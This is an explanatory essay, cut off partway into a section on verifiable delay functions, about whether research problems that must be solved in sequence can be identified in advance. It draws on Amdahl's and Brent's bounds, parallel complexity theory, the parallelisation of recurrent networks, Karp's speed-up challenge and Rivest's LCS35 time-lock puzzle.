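# Can researchers tell in advance which research problems must be solved in sequence?

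## What makes research serial, and why it matters to know early

Serial work consists of steps that must be done in order, so adding people does not shorten it. Parallelisable work can be divided among people or machines and done at the same time. Most research contains some of each. Hiring more people speeds up the labelling of a million galaxy photographs, but finding out how patients fare five years after an operation takes five years, however many doctors are employed. Planners often measure effort in person-years (one person working for one year), which hides this difference because ten person-years can mean ten people for one year or one person for ten. The difference matters because deadlines are set in calendar years. The serial depth of a problem is the length, in calendar time, of its longest chain of dependent steps. A chain that sets the earliest possible finishing date for the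 whole problem is a serial bottleneck.

If time is short, serial work should start first. If a series of steps that takes twenty years starts five years late, it will finish five years late, whereas extra researchers can make up for a late start on work that can be divided among them. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares has argued on this ground that calendar time is a key resource for research on making advanced AI safe. But this advice is useful only if researchers can recognise serial work before they have done it.

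### How much extra workers can save

The best-known limit on the value of extra workers comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against machines built from many processors. He observed that about 40 percent of the instructions in production runs were for data housekeeping, which appeared to be sequential, and that this share had hardly changed in ten years. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve the share but was highly unlikely to cut it to a third. He therefore estimated that throughput could not exceed five to seven times the sequential rate, however many processors were used.

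His paper has no equations. The formula now called Amdahl's law appears in Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, who objected that users given more processors take on bigger problems:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/p)

Here s is the fraction of single-processor running time spent on serial work, and p is the number of processors. As p grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s. If a fifth of the work is serial, the whole job can run at most five times faster, however many processors are used.

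Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applied the same arithmetic to science. If AI does 40 percent of the work ninety times faster, research as a whole goes about 65 percent faster, and infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 67 percent. Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic. It also uses the formula for something slightly different, because the 60 percent of the work that AI doesn't do need not be serial. It could be work that a thousand more technicians would finish in a week. Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, separates the share of tasks that AI performs from the strength of the bottlenecks. In his model, the gain to a field depends on both, and on AI's productivity at the tasks it performs.

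For planning, it helps to replace the single share s with the total work, in person-years, and the depth, which is the number of years the longest chain of dependent steps takes. A team of p workers completes at most p person-years of work in a calendar year, so it needs at least work/p years. It also cannot finish before the longest chain does. The time is therefore at least the larger of work/p and depth.

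There is also an upper limit, which Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, proved in 1974 in a few lines. Suppose that with unlimited workers a job of q equal tasks would take t rounds. Now let only p workers do it, one round after another. A round with m tasks takes them m/p steps, rounded up, which is never more than m/p + (1 − 1/p). Adding this over all t rounds gives q/p + t(1 − 1/p), or, rearranged, t + (q − t)/p. In the terms used above:

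max(work/p, depth) ≤ time ≤ (work − depth)/p + depth

The upper limit assumes a sensible schedule, since any team can take longer by sitting idle.

The table gives the range of finishing times for a problem that needs 100 person-years and whose longest chain is 20 years, before and after someone finds a method that halves the chain. The second range holds if the total work stays the same and no other chain is longer than ten years.

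| Workers | Years needed, 20-year chain | Years needed, 10-year chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 to 36 | 20 to 28 |
| 10 | 20 to 28 | 10 to 19 |
| 100 | 20 to 20.8 | 10 to 10.9 |
| no limit | 20 | 10 |

Going from ten workers to a hundred saves at most eight years, and going from a hundred to a million saves less than one. The new method lets ten workers finish in 19 years or less, which no number of workers could do under the old one. It helps five workers less, because they still have 100 person-years of work to do, which alone takes them 20 years.

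The upper figures again follow Amdahl's law, with s = 20/100. The gap between the upper and lower figures is the time saved by knowing where the chain is. Suppose the other 80 person-years are small independent tasks. If one of ten workers starts on the chain on the first day, the other nine finish everything else in under nine years and the project ends in year 20. If all ten do the independent tasks first, those take eight years, and then nine workers are idle while the tenth works through the chain until year 28. This order loses eight years with ten workers, sixteen with five, and less than one with a hundred. Knowing the chain saves the most time when the size of the team is close to work divided by depth (here five), a ratio that course notes from NYU call the parallelism of a computation and describe as its maximum possible speed-up.

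A result in the same notes weakens the case for foresight. In their idealised setting, a manager who knows nothing about the chain but never leaves a worker idle while a task is ready finishes within work/p + depth. That is at most twice the best possible time. A research field can do worse, because it can put off the whole problem in the belief that a larger workforce will deal with it later. If nobody has begun the chain when the hundred recruits arrive in year 15, the work ends no earlier than year 35.

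Two of the assumptions fit research badly. Brent ignores the time that processors spend communicating, but researchers spend a good deal of time explaining things to each other. More seriously, he assumes that the operations and their dependencies are known at the start. Researchers discover many of these as they go, so they have to guess the depth that goes into the formula.

### Why steps wait

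Delay has at least four causes, and a tool that removes one of them may do nothing for another.

Research is often serial because the next question depends on the last answer. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. Engineers have to identify possible improvements, put them in place and test them, and will probably need several rounds of this. No number of today's engineers could finish in ten minutes. A sufficiently accurate simulator of the production line would help by letting many engineers test changes at once. Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, uses the term "parallelisation technology" for tools and methods that let more research effort be divided, coordinated and recombined at the same time. In his model, the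 useful amount of research effort is limited by either the effort available or this technology, whichever is scarcer.

People can also get around a dependence by guessing. If an experiment has two possible outcomes, two teams can prepare the two follow-ups before the result is in. The number of teams needed doubles with each further experiment, so covering every outcome of ten in a row takes 1,024 teams. Firms do something related when they fund rival approaches to one goal. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) found that it pays to fund more approaches when the stream of benefits is larger and when each approach is less likely to succeed. Funding more approaches improves the odds that one of them works, but it does not reduce the number of steps that must be done in sequence within that approach.

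Experiments also take physical time. Cells divide at their own rate, and computations in an AI training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs in parallel, as Trammell notes, but shortening each run takes something like a faster chip. Faster instruments can shorten this kind of delay, and a simulation can sometimes remove it, but researchers must first check the simulation against enough slow experiments to trust it.

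A third cause is that one researcher, human or AI, may have to keep the whole problem in mind, including the definitions, the failed attempts and the reasons they failed. Giving half of the problem to a colleague then means explaining most of the other half. Better notation and records reduce this burden. A faster or more capable researcher would shorten the work without dividing it, but extra copies of that researcher would help less. According to Trammell, even a million AI researchers are useful only insofar as they avoid duplicating plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work.

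Finally, a field may have to wait for newly trained people. AI could nearly eliminate this delay wherever it can do the work, because new copies of a model start with the same knowledge and don't need years of education. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But copies may help less if the field was waiting for newcomers who would see the problem differently, because copies of one model share its biases. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have, though he expects later systems to be more varied.

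Trammell thinks that parallelisation technology mostly improved fast enough in the past that a shortage of research effort was usually the tighter limit, but he presents no measurements to support this. He also thinks this could change if automation makes the supply of research effort grow much faster, and he says that hardly anyone has studied how quickly parallelisation technology improves.

### Serial by which method?

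Calling a problem serial can mean that it must be solved in sequence by the known method, by every possible method, or by every method likely to be found in time. People easily confuse these three claims, and each needs different evidence.

Some work is serial only by the known method, as with evaluating a nested arithmetic expression such as a + x(b + y(c + z(d + …))). The usual method starts with the innermost bracket and works outwards, so each step has to wait for the one before. An expression with a thousand symbols takes 999 steps in a row. Brent showed that much of this work can be done in parallel. His method cuts the expression in two and calls the value of the inner part u. The whole expression then equals (Au + B)/(Cu + D), where A, B, C and D do not depend on u, so some processors can work out these coefficients while others compute u. Repeating the cut inside each part reduces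 the thousand-symbol expression to fewer than 40 steps, but requires around 3,000 processors and up to ten times as many operations in total. Anyone using the usual method does have to work in sequence, and could not tell from the expression as written that another method exists.

The claim that a problem is serial by every method is much stronger. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle a solver can fill many blanks independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on others. The paper calls a problem parallel if a circuit of manageable width can solve it in a number of layers that grows very slowly with the size of the input (as a power of its logarithm), and inherently serial otherwise. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that some problems with reasonably fast solutions are inherently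 serial. Liu and colleagues caution that the classification applies to a problem in general, so a parallel shortcut may still cover most of the cases that come up in practice. They add that a usable approximate answer may be computable in parallel even when the exact one is not. Both cautions matter a great deal for research, because a research problem is normally one particular case, and researchers are often free to settle for an approximation or change the question.

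A planner needs the remaining claim, that the problem is serial by any method likely to be found in time. This is a forecast, and it depends on the deadline. The robot factory may be serial for a manager who has one year and divisible for one who has twenty, if a good simulator arrives in between. A proof that every method is serial would settle the forecast. Showing that the known method is serial does not, and researchers who say from experience that a problem cannot be rushed have experience only of existing methods. Amdahl made a similar point about sequential computers. He wrote that it was hard at any moment to foresee how engineers would get past the current bottlenecks, since "if it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks," yet they had got past one after another.

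### False alarms and missed bottlenecks

A forecast of whether research is serial can be wrong in two ways. In a false alarm, people expect the work to be serial, but it turns out to be divisible. In a missed bottleneck, they expect the work to be divisible, but it turns out to contain a long serial chain.

The ten workers who left the 20-year chain until last had missed a bottleneck. They find out in year 8, and unless they find a better method, they can't make up the eight years. A team can also make the opposite mistake and see a chain where there is none. Suppose all 100 person-years of work could be divided from the start, so that ten workers could finish in ten years, but the team believes 20 of those person-years form a chain and gives that part to one person. The other nine run out of work shortly before year nine. If they then re-examine the supposed chain and see that they can share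 it, all ten still finish in year 10 and the mistake causes no delay. If they never re-examine it, the project ends in year 20.

A missed bottleneck is also easier to notice than a false alarm, because it causes a delay that somebody will eventually have to explain. People discover a false alarm only if they try to divide the work and succeed, and those who believe a task is serial have little reason to try. Histories of finished projects will therefore tend to undercount false alarms.

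## What computer science can prove about tasks that must be done in order

Since the 1970s, computer scientists have looked for proofs that certain tasks must be done in order, whatever method is used. Their job is easier than a research planner's because they can specify exactly what a computation must produce before anyone runs it. Even so, their strongest general results depend on an unproven assumption.

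### Problems that many processors can solve very fast

The theory concerns how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the size of its input, n. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, call a problem feasible if the time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Feasible problems make up the class P. For some of them, parallel machines bring the time down to a fixed power of log n, using a number of processors that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. (Log n is the number of times n must be halved to reach 1, about 20 when n is a million.) These problems make up the class NC ("Nick's Class", after the computer scientist Nick Pippenger). A problem is inherently sequential if it is in P but not in NC.

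These definitions describe how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, and a planner could easily read too much into them. A problem whose best parallel method takes √n steps would still count as inherently sequential, even though that method would cut a million steps to a thousand. Membership in NC may also help little at practical sizes. If the time grows as (log n)⁴, an input of 65,536 items takes about 65,536 steps, which is no better than handling the items one at a time.

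Greenlaw and colleagues wrote in 1995 that "we know of no provably inherently sequential problem", and no one has yet proved whether P and NC differ.

Researchers can prove that a problem is P-complete. Richard Ladner gave the standard example in 1975. In the circuit value problem, the input is a wiring diagram of logic gates and their starting signals, and the task is to find the final output. The obvious method works through the gates in order, since each gate needs the outputs of earlier ones. Ladner showed how to translate any problem in P into such a circuit, using a translation that runs fast in parallel. A very fast parallel method for circuits would therefore give one for every problem in P, and NC would equal P. To show that another problem is P-complete, a researcher translates circuits into that problem. This translation must also run fast in parallel, because a slow one would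 cancel the gain.

A P-completeness proof therefore shows that a problem is inherently sequential unless NC equals P. A very fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would yield one for all of them, so each failure to find such a method for any of them is also evidence that the others have none.

Even so, many cases of a P-complete problem may be easier. Linear programming, which means choosing the best quantities subject to a set of limits, is P-complete, but a restricted two-variable version has a highly parallel method. Finding the maximum flow through a network of pipes is also P-complete, but it has a highly parallel method if each pipe can carry only one unit or none. Greenlaw and colleagues suggest that a designer who runs into a P-complete subproblem should check whether the cases at hand are easier, or break up the larger problem differently.

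### Tasks that only looked sequential

The table shows how to compute the running totals of eight numbers in three rounds, although the task seems serial because each total is the previous total plus a new number. Computing the totals one after another takes seven additions in a row. In each of the three rounds, every position adds the value that stood a certain distance to its left when the round began. That distance is one place in the first round, two in the second and four in the third.

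| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| After round 1 (one place) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| After round 2 (two places) | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 19 | 17 | 22 |
| After round 3 (four places) | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 14 | 23 | 25 | 31 |

A million numbers take 20 rounds instead of 999,999 additions in a row. The method does more additions in total, 17 instead of 7 in this example and about 19 million instead of one million for the million numbers. Computer scientists call the running totals prefix sums and this kind of method a parallel scan. It works because the grouping of additions doesn't matter, so one processor can add the fifth number to the sixth before another has computed the total of the first four.

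Sorting a list looks partly serial for a different reason. If each processor sorts a share of the list and pairs of processors then merge their shares, a single processor has to go through all n items in the last merge. Using more than about log n processors therefore helps little. But this bottleneck comes from merging, which sorting doesn't require. Greenlaw and colleagues describe another method, which gives every pair of items its own processor and compares all the pairs at once. The number of smaller items determines each item's place in the sorted list, and processors can count them in about log n rounds.

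Experts misjudged a harder example, the maximal independent set problem. The task is to choose points in a network so that no two are linked and no further point could be added. The obvious method goes down a list of the points and takes each one that has no link to a point already taken. According to Luby (1986), in *A Simple Parallel Algorithm for the Maximal Independent Set Problem*, Leslie Valiant noted that the problem might have no fast parallel method. Cook strengthened this belief by proving that finding the particular set the list method produces is P-complete. Then Richard Karp and Avi Wigderson found a parallel method whose running time grows as (log n)⁴, a result Luby calls surprising.

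Luby's own method is simpler. Every point gets a random number and joins the set if its number is lower than those of all its neighbours. The new members and their neighbours then leave the network, and the remaining points get new numbers. All the draws and comparisons in a round can happen at once. Luby proved that each round removes, on average, at least a fixed fraction of the remaining links, so the number of rounds grows only as log n and the total time as (log n)². He also found a version that needs no random numbers and whose time grows at the same rate.

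Suppose five points, A to E, stand in a row, each linked to the next, and are given the random numbers 4, 2, 7, 5 and 1. B and E have lower numbers than their neighbours, so they join, the other three leave, and the method ends after one round. The list method would have chosen A, C and E, which is also a correct answer. Cook's proof still holds, but it covers only the problem of finding the answer that the list method gives. Luby observes that, after Cook's result, either no fast parallel method existed or it would have a completely different design from the sequential one.

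### Solving every time step at once

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal state at each step. If s_t is the state after step t, then s_t = f_t(s_{t−1}), where f_t is the update rule for that step. Liu and colleagues write that nobody can skip these steps, because the states change "nonlinearly and unpredictably". By their count, a recurrent network with 96 layers needs 96n sequential steps to read n items.

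If the updates are linear, a parallel scan can do the job. The two steps s → as + b and s → cs + d combine into the single step s → cas + (cb + d), which has the same form, so processors can combine neighbouring steps before anyone knows the state that enters them. Nonlinear steps don't combine so neatly. Newton-type methods get round this by guessing the entire sequence of states and then correcting it in repeated passes:

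1. Guess all the states from s_1 to s_T.
2. For every time step at once, work out the update rule's value and slope at the guessed previous state.
3. Replace each update rule by the straight line with that value and slope, which gives: new s_t = f_t(old s_{t−1}) + slope × (new s_{t−1} − old s_{t−1}).
4. Solve this linear chain with a parallel scan, which takes about log T rounds.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the states stop changing.

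The starting state is correct, so the first pass gets s_1 exactly right, the second gets at least s_2 right as well, and so on. The method therefore needs at most T passes. But each pass takes much more computation than one ordinary step, so the method is worth using only if it finishes in far fewer than T passes.

*A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) reports order-of-magnitude speed-ups over step-by-step evaluation on gated recurrent units, a common kind of recurrent network, although the networks were untrained, with random weights. Newton's method and two of its relatives, quasi-Newton and Jacobi iterations, did well, but a third relative, Picard iterations, needed nearly T passes. Someone who had tried only Picard iterations could have concluded that the networks were sequential. On a different task, the S5 word problem, Newton's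 method finished in one pass and the other three methods needed nearly T.

*ParaRNN* (2025) adapted the idea to training at the scale of large language models. Training also requires a backward pass to work out how to adjust the network, but that pass is linear, so a single parallel step is enough. *Switching Linear Attention* (September 2026) combines Newton iterations with cutting the sequence into chunks. States still pass from one chunk to the next in order, but a sequence of 8,192 steps in chunks of 64 would have only 128 chunks.

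Xavier Gonzalez's dissertation, *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026), presents this line of work as a challenge to the conventional wisdom that recurrent networks are "inherently sequential". Its claim applies only to predictable networks.

### A test that can come before the computation

Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, define this condition and offer it as a way to determine in advance whether parallel evaluation is practical. A system is predictable if small disturbances die out and unpredictable if they grow. The measure is the largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, which is the average rate of growth per step over a long run:

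λ = limit, as T grows, of (1/T) log ‖J_T J_{T−1} … J_1‖

Here J_t is the matrix of slopes of the update rule at step t, and the bars measure how much the product of these matrices can stretch a small disturbance. After t steps, a disturbance is about e^(λt) times its original size. Over a hundred steps, it shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 if λ is −0.1 and grows by the same factor if λ is +0.1.

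Predictability should make the work easier to divide. In a predictable system, each step depends on the one before, but the effect of early steps fades, so the state at step 10,000 hardly depends on the state at step 9,800. A processor could therefore start at step 9,800 from a rough guess, without waiting for the earlier steps, and still reach nearly the right state by step 10,000. In a chaotic system, the same guess would lead to a state completely different from the right one.

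Gonzalez and colleagues turn this into a theorem about the mismatch between each guessed state and the state the update rule would produce from the guessed state before it. Newton-type methods search for a guess with zero total mismatch. Suppose a guess has a tiny error in s_1 but follows the update rules perfectly from there. The total mismatch is tiny, yet in a chaotic system the later states may be very wrong. Very different guesses then have almost equally small mismatches, so any method that searches by reducing the mismatch gets little guidance toward the correct states.

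The theorem bounds √μ, which measures how steeply the mismatch rises around the right answer. In the simplest case, where disturbances grow or shrink at a steady rate, √μ is at least 1 − e^λ for a predictable system, however long the sequence. With λ = −0.1, that is about 0.095. For an unpredictable system, √μ is at most e^(−λ(T−1)), which is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for λ = +0.1 and a thousand steps. Gonzalez and colleagues also show that the total time for predictable systems grows at worst as (log T)², with one log from the scan and the other from the number of passes. This holds as long as errors do not first grow with the length of the sequence during the early passes, and strong enough damping prevents that growth.

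In their experiments on a family of recurrent networks whose exponent they could adjust, the number of passes rose sharply as λ went from negative to positive. On an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, the parallel method was about ten times faster than step-by-step evaluation for predictable networks and about ten times slower for unpredictable ones. A system that passes through unstable regions can still be quick to evaluate if it is predictable on average.

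The team then tried nine chaotic systems over 30,000 steps. The Lorenz system, a simplified model of the weather, needed all 30,000 passes. For each system they also tested a stable "observer", which reconstructs the full state from partial measurements, and these needed between 2 and 14 passes. This is useful to engineers who have measurements, but it doesn't speed up simulating a chaotic system from its starting state alone.

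The sign of the exponent was a better guide to the number of passes than its size. The Rössler system, with an exponent of 0.01, took 29,288 passes, while the ABC system, with an exponent of 0.16, took 4,243. Chua's circuit, with an exponent of 0.02, took only 697. If each pass needs about 15 rounds of a scan, Chua's circuit needs roughly 10,500 rounds in a row, about a third of the 30,000 ordinary steps. Each round involves more work than an ordinary step, so this may not save any time, but a positive exponent does not rule out a faster run.

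How early the test can be used depends on whether the user designed the system. The designer of a network can restrict its weights so that it is always stable, and then knows before the first run that parallel evaluation will work. Gonzalez and colleagues cite a recurrent language model with seven billion parameters whose developers limited the size of the weights and saw fast convergence. Someone studying an unfamiliar system usually has to run it for a while to estimate the exponent, because the exponent is an average along the path that the system takes.

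The test is also much better at showing that work is divisible than at showing that it is serial. The rule s → 2s counts as unpredictable because it doubles every disturbance, but it is linear, so Newton's method solves it in one pass. Even the chaotic rule x → 4x(1 − x) can be shortcut. If the starting value is sin²θ, the value after t steps is sin²(2^t θ), which can be computed directly given enough digits of θ.

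This last example also avoids a limit set by an older proof. Gonzalez and colleagues credit Laurent Hyafil and H. T. Kung with showing in the 1970s that parallel processors speed up linear recursions but not a broad class of nonlinear ones, to which this rule belongs. For this rule, the formula after t steps contains x raised to the power 2^t, and a round of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions can at most double the highest power, so at least t rounds are necessary. The argument needs no unproved assumption about NC and P. But it covers only those four operations, so it doesn't rule out the shortcut, which uses a sine.

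### The case that some steps cannot be skipped

Liu and colleagues, by contrast, argue in their serial scaling hypothesis that progress on many important machine learning problems requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation. One of their examples is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. Eight rules determine each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, and billiard balls that bounce off walls and each other can too, in principle. Predicting either one in general is therefore as hard to do in parallel as the circuit value problem. The hypothesis also covers sequential decisions and mathematical questions.

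Their rule of thumb is that a problem is probably inherently serial if it looks like the circuit value problem, with steps that follow easily from earlier ones but are difficult to skip. The steps in a running total also follow easily from earlier ones, but they can be skipped. Applying the rule therefore depends on knowing whether anyone can skip steps, which is what a forecaster is trying to find out.

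Liu and colleagues cite suggestive experiments by other groups. On four mathematics benchmarks, language models did better with one long chain of reasoning than with a majority vote among shorter ones, for the same total amount of text. In a simulated task of controlling a humanoid body, a network with eight narrow layers beat one with four layers that were sixteen times wider. But voting is a weak way to divide a problem, since each chain works through the whole problem separately. These results favour sequence over particular parallel methods, and a better parallel method might do well. Liu and colleagues call for more experiments to measure how serial practical tasks are.

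Liu and colleagues' statement that nobody can skip the steps of a recurrent network conflicts with the speed-ups less than it seems to, because the two mostly concern different networks. Liu and colleagues consider what recurrent networks can compute in the worst case, and their explanation relies on the states changing unpredictably. The large speed-ups come from networks in which the influence of early steps fades. If Liu and colleagues are right, a model that is easy to run in parallel cannot solve inherently serial problems. A designer who makes a network predictable to speed up training may therefore be giving up some of what a step-by-step network could do.

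### Research has no complete specification

All these results start from a complete description of the input, the permitted operations and what counts as an answer. A research problem rarely comes with any of these. It also has no update rule whose slopes someone could calculate, because the next experiment depends on outcomes nobody has seen yet.

The idea behind the predictability test may still be useful to a research team, which could ask how much its later work would change if an early result came out the other way. If it would hardly change, the later work can probably begin now. But the team would be judging work it has not yet done, and it would have no exponent to check that judgement against.

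## Public wagers that a computation could not be split

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have publicly claimed several times that a computation would have to run largely in sequence, and invited others to prove them wrong. Alan Karp offered a cash prize, Ron Rivest locked a time capsule, and researchers at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, planned to make part of the network depend on such a claim. None of them had a proof, but they made their claims in advance, so we can check how far each was right.

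### A hundred dollars for a 200-fold speed-up

Late in 1985 Karp, then at IBM, returned from a conference where he had heard about machines with 1,000 processors and a proposal for one with a million, and wondered whether such machines were the best way to do general scientific computing. In *Karp Challenge* (Karp, 1985), he offered $100 to the first person to make a general-purpose parallel computer run at least 200 times faster than a single processor by the end of 1995. The winner had to run three different programs from start to finish, including input and output, and time the same problems on one processor using the best sequential method. Karp excluded "embarrassingly parallel" problems, such as processing many independent streams of signals.

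Denning (1988) pointed out in *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* that, by Amdahl's law, a speedup ceiling of 200 assumes that at least half a percent of the work in practical programs is serial. It is unclear how firmly Karp believed in the ceiling. *A look back on 30 years of the Gordon Bell Prize*, a history he co-wrote with Bell, Bailey and others, reports that he told a journalist "I don't think anyone can do it" and offered only $100 "because somebody might". Denning thought it obvious that Karp did not consider the limit unbreakable, and according to the blog post *Gordon Bell* (2024), Karp suspected that somebody would win.

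Gordon Bell, who ran the computing directorate of the US National Science Foundation, liked the challenge but expected no winner, so he added a yearly prize of his own for the best speed-up. In 1987 he forecast speed-ups of tenfold by 1992 and a hundredfold by 1997 (Bell, 2017).

Seven teams entered in the first year. Many of the entries ran between 2.5 and 16 times faster than one processor, and a group from Yale, Bell Labs and Caltech reached speed-ups of 40 and 100. The winners were Gustafson, Montry and Benner of Sandia National Laboratories. In *Development of Parallel Methods for a 1024-Processor Hypercube* (1988), they measured speed-up in two ways, first with a fixed problem size and then with a problem enlarged in proportion to the number of processors.

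| Problem | Speed-up, same problem | Speed-up, enlarged problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waves passing a set of baffles | 637 | 1,020 |
| Unstable fluid flow | 519 | 1,009 |
| Bending of a loaded beam | 502 | 1,019 |

Karp's rules required running the same problem on both machines, so the team won his $100 with the first column of results. Those results correspond to a serial share of 0.06 to 0.1 percent, well below the 0.5 percent implied by his ceiling. Amdahl's formula itself was accurate. For a serial share of 0.1 percent and 1,024 processors, it gives a speedup of 506, close to the 502 the team measured for the beam.

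The team had worked hard to get the serial share that low. One processor took four and a half hours to solve the beam problem. The full machine took 32 seconds, but a perfect split would have taken 16. Most of the difference was time spent passing messages between processors, even though the team had rearranged the method so that the processors pooled their results only once per iteration. The serial share therefore depended partly on how people wrote the program, and measuring existing programs could not show how far it might fall. According to Bell and colleagues, the result almost didn't happen, because the Sandia group was about to lose its funding and got permission to continue just long enough to enter.

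The second column needs a different formula, which Gustafson credits to his Sandia colleague E. Barsis:

scaled speed-up = N − (N − 1)s′

N is the number of processors, and s′ is the share of the parallel machine's running time spent on serial work. Suppose a job takes 100 seconds on 1,024 processors and one of those seconds is serial, so s′ is 0.01. A single processor would need that one second plus 99 × 1,024 seconds for the rest, or about 28 hours, so the speed-up is 1,014. Amdahl's law allows a speed-up of only 91 for a serial share of 1 percent, but it measures that share on a single processor. In this job, the single-processor share is one second in 101,377, or about 0.001 percent, and Amdahl's law then also gives 1,014.

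Amdahl's arithmetic was correct, but the assumption that people would run the same problem on a bigger machine was wrong. In practice, engineers used the extra processors for finer grids or more variables, while the time for loading the program and other serial work hardly grew. The extra processors can give someone a more detailed answer in the same time, but someone waiting for one particular answer still faces Amdahl's limit. Likewise, a research field that doubles its staff may take on larger questions without answering its original question any sooner.

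The newspapers reported that Sandia had overturned a law of computing. Denning disagreed, writing that many specialists had expected such speed-ups and were close to showing them. He also warned that the result would not extend to every problem. The Sandia problems divide a region into a grid whose points exchange data only with their neighbours, which suits this kind of machine. But in some image processing, the processors first find outlines in separate pieces of a picture and then join them up. Processors whose pieces contain few outlines sit idle in the second phase.

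Karp's exclusion of "embarrassingly parallel" problems also left room for argument. In December 1985, John Rice and C. Bajaj of Purdue University replied to him that a working definition of the term was any problem that a parallel machine could speed up 199 times or more. Under that definition, nobody could have won. Defenders of a claim that work is serial can always preserve it by setting aside each counterexample as a special case, but Karp paid the wager instead.

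### A puzzle meant to last 35 years

Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, wanted a computation that extra machines could not speed up. In 1999 MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science celebrated its 35th anniversary with a time capsule that was to stay shut until someone solved his puzzle, LCS35. He designed the puzzle to take 35 years to solve.

The solver starts with 2, squares it, divides by a large number n, and keeps the remainder, then does the same to that remainder, for t squarings in all. Jane Street's *Really Low Latency Multipliers and Cryptographic Puzzles* reproduces the small example that came with the puzzle, in which n is 253 and t is 10. The remainders are 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71, and the last is the answer. The solver needs the fifth remainder, 81, to do the sixth squaring.

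The person who sets the puzzle can take a shortcut because they know that 253 is 11 × 23. By a theorem of Euler's, they can subtract multiples of 10 × 22 = 220 from the exponent of 2 without changing the remainder. Ten squarings produce the exponent 1,024, and subtracting four 220s leaves 144. Since 144 is 128 + 16, they can multiply the seventh remainder by the fourth to get 36 × 9 = 324, which leaves the answer, 71, when divided by 253. The shortcut saves little in this small example. In the real puzzle n has about 2,048 binary digits, and Rivest needed only a few thousand multiplications, while anyone who didn't know the two factors had to do about 80 trillion squarings in a row.

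Rivest knew of no other way to avoid doing the steps in sequence, but he could not prove that none exists. Cryptographers call this a sequentiality assumption. They assume that parallel machines cannot speed up a given computation, and they base their work on that.

Rivest also had to forecast computer speeds to convert 35 years into a number of squarings. The program that generated the puzzle (Rivest, 1999) assumes 3,000 squarings a second in 1999, with growth of about 22 percent a year until 2012 and 7.5 percent a year after that. In his notes, he expected chips to run at about 10 gigahertz by 2012, but ordinary processors never reached that speed.

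Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, found the answer on 15 April 2019. Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, gives Fabrot's computing time as three years and three months, but MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* gives three and a half years. A group called Cryptophage finished on 10 May after only two months, using chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure.

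Both solvers did the squarings in order rather than splitting the chain, but they did them much faster than Rivest had projected in 1999. Fabrot must have averaged about 780,000 a second, compared with 61,000 to 75,000 in Rivest's schedule for those years. Cryptophage averaged about 15 million.

Such chips get much of their speed from parallel work inside each squaring. Squaring a number with a thousand binary digits takes thousands of small multiplications, which a chip can do at the same time. Adding up the products normally means passing carries along the whole length of the result, but Jane Street describes designs that give each block of digits a spare bit, so a carry only has to reach the next block. In a later contest on a smaller version of the puzzle, one such design took 25 billionths of a second per squaring.

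In a talk the same week, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest judged that his forecast had been within a factor of two, since the puzzle lasted 20 years instead of 35. This makes the forecast look more accurate than it was, because Fabrot was not computing for most of those 20 years. On the 1999 schedule, someone who started when he did, around January 2016, would have finished in about 2035, but Fabrot took only a sixth of that time.

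The date of the solution also depended on whether anybody tried. In ScienceBlogs' *Top 50 cryptogram solved* (2019), the codebreaking writer Klaus Schmeh recalls writing in 2017 that he knew of nobody working on the puzzle and expected no solution before 2033. When he wrote that, Fabrot's computer had already been running for a year or more. Rivest had not heard of Fabrot either.

Abadi, Ristea and colleagues (2023) cite LCS35 as an example of how hard it is to predict solvers' speed. The designer of a puzzle that must not open early has to set its difficulty for the fastest solver in the world, and that solver's equipment can improve more the longer the puzzle runs.

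Rivest's replacement puzzle requires 2⁵⁶ squarings, about 900 times as many as the original, and uses a longer n of 3,072 binary digits. MIT expects it to take at least 15 years. To finish in exactly 15, a solver would have to average about 150 million squarings a second, ten times Cryptophage's rate on shorter numbers. This time Rivest also invited solutions to shorter "milestone" versions, according to ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019). Outsiders can use these solutions to track how fast squaring is getting before anyone solves the full puzzle.

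### MinRoot and the parallel shortcut

Only someone who knows the factors of n can check an answer to LCS35 quickly, which is a drawback for public use. A verifiable delay function takes a long series of steps to compute, but anyone can check the result quickly. Ethereum's researchers wanted one for choosing random numbers because the network's existing method, RANDAO, lets participants bias the outcome slightly. If the outcome took long enough to compute, participants could not tell in time which contribution would favour them.

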